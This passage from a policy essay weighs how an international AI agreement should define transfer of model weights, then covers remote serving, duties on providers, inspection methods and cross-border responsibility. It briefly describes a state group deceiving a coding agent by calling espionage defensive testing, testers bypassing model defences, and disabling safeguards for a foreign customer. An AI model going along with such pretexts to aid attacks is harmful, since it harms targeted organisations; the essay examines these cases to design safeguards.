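| A copy sent to a foreign laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An encrypted backup abroad, with the keys at home | No | No | No |
| The owner's servers in a leased foreign site | Disputed | No, if the site is secure | No |
| A sealed copy for a foreign government | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| A foreign employee with the weights | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
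| A foreign customer who can customise the model | No | Disputed | Yes |
| An ordinary foreign user | No | No | Yes |

At the leased site, readable weights are on the owner's machines in someone else's building. If only the owner's staff can open the server cages, it would be odd to say that a copy has reached the landlord. A government worried about what the host country might do would still want to count this as a transfer, because that country's police could now get access to the weights. A possession rule would have to specify whether it depends on who holds the weights or where they are.

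The sealed copy is harder to classify. The foreign government holds the hardware but can't read the weights inside, so a lawyer could argue that it hasn't received a readable copy. Under the control definition, the answer depends on how often the machine needs the owner's permission to keep running. If it needs permission every day, the owner still controls the model. If it can run offline for years, the government can run the model without the owner's consent, even though it can't copy or alter it.

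A government would probably want a sealed copy so that nobody could cut off its access overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. It would therefore be most willing to buy the version that counts as a transfer. The two sides could compromise on permission that lasts a few months, but the government would control the copy during those months.

The foreign employee has a readable copy. Whether she has control depends on whether "can" means being able to copy the file, which she is, or being allowed to, which she isn't. An agreement should go by ability, because someone willing to steal the weights would ignore a ban on copying. That test would cover many people. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, though many will have become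 citizens. The agreement would therefore need an exemption for employees who work under strict limits on copying.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists API access to a model and API access to fine-tuning as different levels of access. A customer with fine-tuning access can alter the model, but only with the provider's tools, and the provider can refuse the job or delete the result. The customer therefore doesn't control the model unless they can download the new weights, which would also give them possession. A customised model that stays with the provider could still be dangerous if the customer has trained away its safeguards, so the provider should test it again before serving it.

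The table leaves out publication, which isn't aimed at any particular foreigner. A developer that puts weights on a public website lets anyone take possession and control of them. An agreement would have to explicitly count publication as transfer, because otherwise a developer could publish a model it wasn't allowed to send abroad.

Defining transfer by possession or by control gives the same result in most of these cases. Where the results differ, control is the better test because it can cover a sealed copy that runs unattended abroad and exclude a secure server in a rented building. Defining transfer by access is much broader and would count nearly every foreign customer of an AI company as a recipient.

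### The case for counting it

People can use a model to do harm without having its weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent for espionage. *Sovereign by necessity* recounts that the group falsely described the work to the model as defensive security testing and used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. It never had the weights, so under the possession and control definitions no transfer to the group took place.

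The group might have used a downloaded model instead, but it would probably have done worse. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, which can be downloaded, with the leading closed models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did. Even so, a hostile government would lose a useful tool if it lost access to closed models.

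Exempting remote serving would also invite evasion. Suppose an agreement bans an American developer from sending its weights to a foreign laboratory. The developer could reserve a thousand accelerators in Virginia for the laboratory, turn off the safeguards, promise not to look at the requests, and sign a ten-year contract. The laboratory would then have most of the benefits of a copy and could use the model for banned research around the clock.

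That is a good reason not to exempt every service, but it doesn't justify treating every user's access as a transfer. The agreement could treat a service as putting the customer in control of the model if the provider has given up the ability to see what the customer is doing or to stop it. It would then count the laboratory's contract as a transfer, but not a teacher's chatbot subscription.

### The case against

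A provider can log requests, limit them and cut off a customer, but it can't recall a copy of the weights. The espionage case also supports this argument. Anthropic could notice the campaign because the group was using its service. If the group had been running a stolen copy on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine.

Anthropic still found the campaign only after it had begun, so logging is much better at limiting harm than at preventing it. The records also belong to the provider. Just Security warns that someone who prompts a public model leaves very little evidence that an outsider could find independently. Other governments would have to trust the provider to check its records and report what it found.

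The access definition would also be very hard to administer. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before any transfer of AI chips. If the same procedure applied to user accounts, a thousand officials who each reviewed a hundred accounts a day would need almost three years to get through 100 million users. The agreement could pre-approve most people, much as the American rule of January 2025 exempted most transactions with close allies. But those users would then depend on an exemption that a government could withdraw, and the agreement would have gained very little by calling their subscriptions transfers.

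Customers who expect disruption can switch to open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. They were writing less than three weeks after the order, so it can't have caused much of that rise, and developers who use OpenRouter are probably more willing than most to change models. The figures are better evidence that customers have alternatives than that the order made them switch. If a customer runs an open model on its own servers, no provider can monitor how it uses the model.

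The burden would be greatest for countries without advanced models of their own. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, so a hospital in Kenya or a bank in Peru that wants the best closed models has to use them remotely. Without access, it would be less able to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks and less productive than competitors elsewhere.

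How an agreement treats remote serving could affect whether countries join at all. The preamble to MIRI's draft includes a promise to "preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems", copied from the nuclear treaty's promise to share peaceful technology. A country with no large data centres gives up little by accepting limits on training, but it also has little reason to accept inspections unless it gets something in return. Reliable access to good models is the obvious incentive. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) also proposes a three-layer system in which access has its own layer, separate from extreme risks.

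Remote serving should therefore not count as transfer merely because the user is abroad, but the espionage case is a strong reason to regulate it.

### A separate duty on services

The agreement could instead put a duty on anyone who serves a covered model, whoever the customers are. No published draft appears to set out such a duty in full, although governments and companies have tried most of its parts.

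Identity checks could depend on what the customer asks the model to do. Someone who asks for recipes would give no more information than today. A company that wants working attack code would have to prove who it is and explain why it needs the code. The provider could check organisations without recording each employee's nationality, as it did for the approved American users of Mythos 5 in June. Spies would still set up front companies, so the provider would have to check again when an account's behaviour changed.

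Limits based on capability need an agreed trigger. Tech Policy Press notes that American officials already test new models before release, but that no published standard links their findings to restrictions. An agreement could set one. For example, if a model completed the 32-step network attack in more than half of its attempts with its safeguards off, the provider could offer its full hacking abilities only to verified organisations. Based on the July results, this rule would have covered the strongest closed models but not Kimi K3. The technical body would have to revise the test as open models caught up.

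Filters alone wouldn't enforce such a limit. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70 per cent of the time. The provider would also need to watch for accounts that repeatedly try to get past the filters, and cap the number of requests. The cap would make it harder to train a rival model on the answers.

A government that discovers an attack should be able to ask the provider to suspend the account responsible. The dispute procedure in MIRI's draft gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which is quick for a treaty but far too slow if a model is breaking into a hospital's network. It would be better if the provider suspended the account first and officials reviewed the evidence afterwards. The suspension could lapse after a week unless officials confirmed the evidence.

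Suspending a whole model is much more serious, and should require published criteria and the agreement of several governments. *Sovereign by necessity* says that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy for the June shutdown, and proposes that governments negotiate guarantees of access. The duty could include such a guarantee, so that hospitals and electricity companies would keep a restricted version of the model during a review.

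The duty would also create risks. An authoritarian government could ask a provider to suspend a journalist's account by claiming she is a hacker, so the agreement would have to limit requests to specified harms and let the provider challenge them. Logs are also attractive to intelligence services. *Sovereign by necessity* draws on research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who observed that a state at the centre of a network can both monitor traffic and cut it off. A foreign ministry that uses an American model may reasonably worry about who reads its questions.

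The agreement could let the provider keep the logs and disclose them only for a named account under investigation. The ministry could also insist on a copy of the model that runs in its own country, though someone would then have to protect that copy.

The duty would work much better for closed models than for open ones. A Japanese company that served Kimi K3 would have to check its customers, but a customer who disliked the checks could download the weights and rent chips to run them. Only the chip owner could then notice how the model was being used.

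### What an inspector could observe

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that among the conditions governments might set for relaxing an AI agreement, those that capture the real risk are generally harder to verify. The same is true of definitions of transfer. A definition based on access comes closest to covering what causes harm, but is the hardest of the three to check.

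Under the possession definition, an inspector would look for readable copies. She could ask the developer to list every place that holds the weights, compare the list with storage and network records, and check which machines had received a decryption key. These checks might reveal careless copying, but they would not rule out other copies, because a portable drive in a cupboard uses no electricity and sends no traffic.

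Surprise inspections work reasonably well for missiles but would be much less useful for model weights. MIRI's draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site, which is enough time to send a one-terabyte file more than 100 times over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but those searches would not stop an upload.

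A hidden copy is easier to detect when someone runs it, because running it takes chips. But under the draft's threshold of 16 H100s, someone could still run a one-terabyte model on a cluster too small to monitor. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on 13 of them, leaving three for working memory. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would need at least 18, which is just over the limit. MIRI chose the threshold mainly to prevent training. Negotiators who also cared about stolen weights would have to lower it or accept that small groups could run one copy undetected.

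An inspector can test who controls a copy more easily if she knows where it is. She could ask the owner to withhold permission for an hour and see whether the machine abroad stops. If it keeps running, the host has control, regardless of the contract. She could also check who has administrator rights and whether the hardware is the kind the owner approved.

To check where the machine is, she could send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres away. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends this method for tracking chips. It would also work for a sealed copy, provided nobody had stolen the secret key that identifies the machine, but none of these tests would reveal a second copy.

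To check remote access, an inspector would rely mostly on the provider's account records. She could check a random sample of accounts to see whether the provider had verified the customers it was required to. She could also open accounts under false names, ask for restricted help, and see how long the provider took to react. Over a year, these checks would give a fair picture of how well the provider verified customers and responded to restricted requests, but they wouldn't show that every user was harmless.

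The physical monitoring in MIRI's draft would add less. Inspectors could often tell from the traffic between chips whether a company was training a model or running one, but not who was using the model or why. MIRI considers it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, and is unsure how well anyone could monitor use. This is another reason to make the provider responsible for its service, since inspectors can check a provider's procedures without judging every request.

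### Who is answerable when three countries are involved

Suppose an American company runs its model on servers in Japan, and someone in Brazil uses it to attack a hospital in Spain. Each of the three governments that could act has a reason to leave the problem to the others. Brazil can arrest the user but can't see the requests. Japan can enter the data centre but doesn't know which account is responsible. The United States can give the company orders, but the machines and the user are both abroad.

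MIRI's draft addresses a similar problem in its rules on banned research. In its example, a company in one country hires a worker in a second, who operates chips in a third. Each government must prevent the part that happens in its own territory, so the company can't escape the ban by splitting the work across countries. The draft also forbids members to host such research or provide the chips for it.

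Putting one government in charge of remote serving would help. The best candidate is the home country of the company that can close the customer's account, because closing the account is the quickest and narrowest way to stop the harm. That company may not be the one that trained the model. When Amazon sells access to Claude from its own machines, Amazon would be responsible for the customer, and Anthropic for testing the model and setting its safeguards. If a reseller hid its customers' identities, the company supplying the reseller would have to obtain those identities or stop the supply.

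Japan would have to admit inspectors and protect the weights on its territory. It should order the machines shut down only as a last resort, because that would cut off every other customer they serve. Brazil would have to investigate the user and answer questions about whether an account belonged to a real person or company. Spain would send its request to the United States and copy the provider to avoid diplomatic delays.

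A provider could try to avoid these rules by moving its headquarters to a country outside the agreement. If its servers were still in Japan, Japan could require it to accept the service duty as a condition of hosting. If the servers moved too, the members could refuse to sell the provider more chips and could block its service within their own borders. Neither measure would stop it from serving the rest of the world with the chips it already had.

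Moving the servers would not be a transfer under the control definition, because the same company would still be running the model. The agreement would therefore also need a rule to stop an owner from taking a covered model to a country that had not accepted the duty, even if the owner kept the keys.
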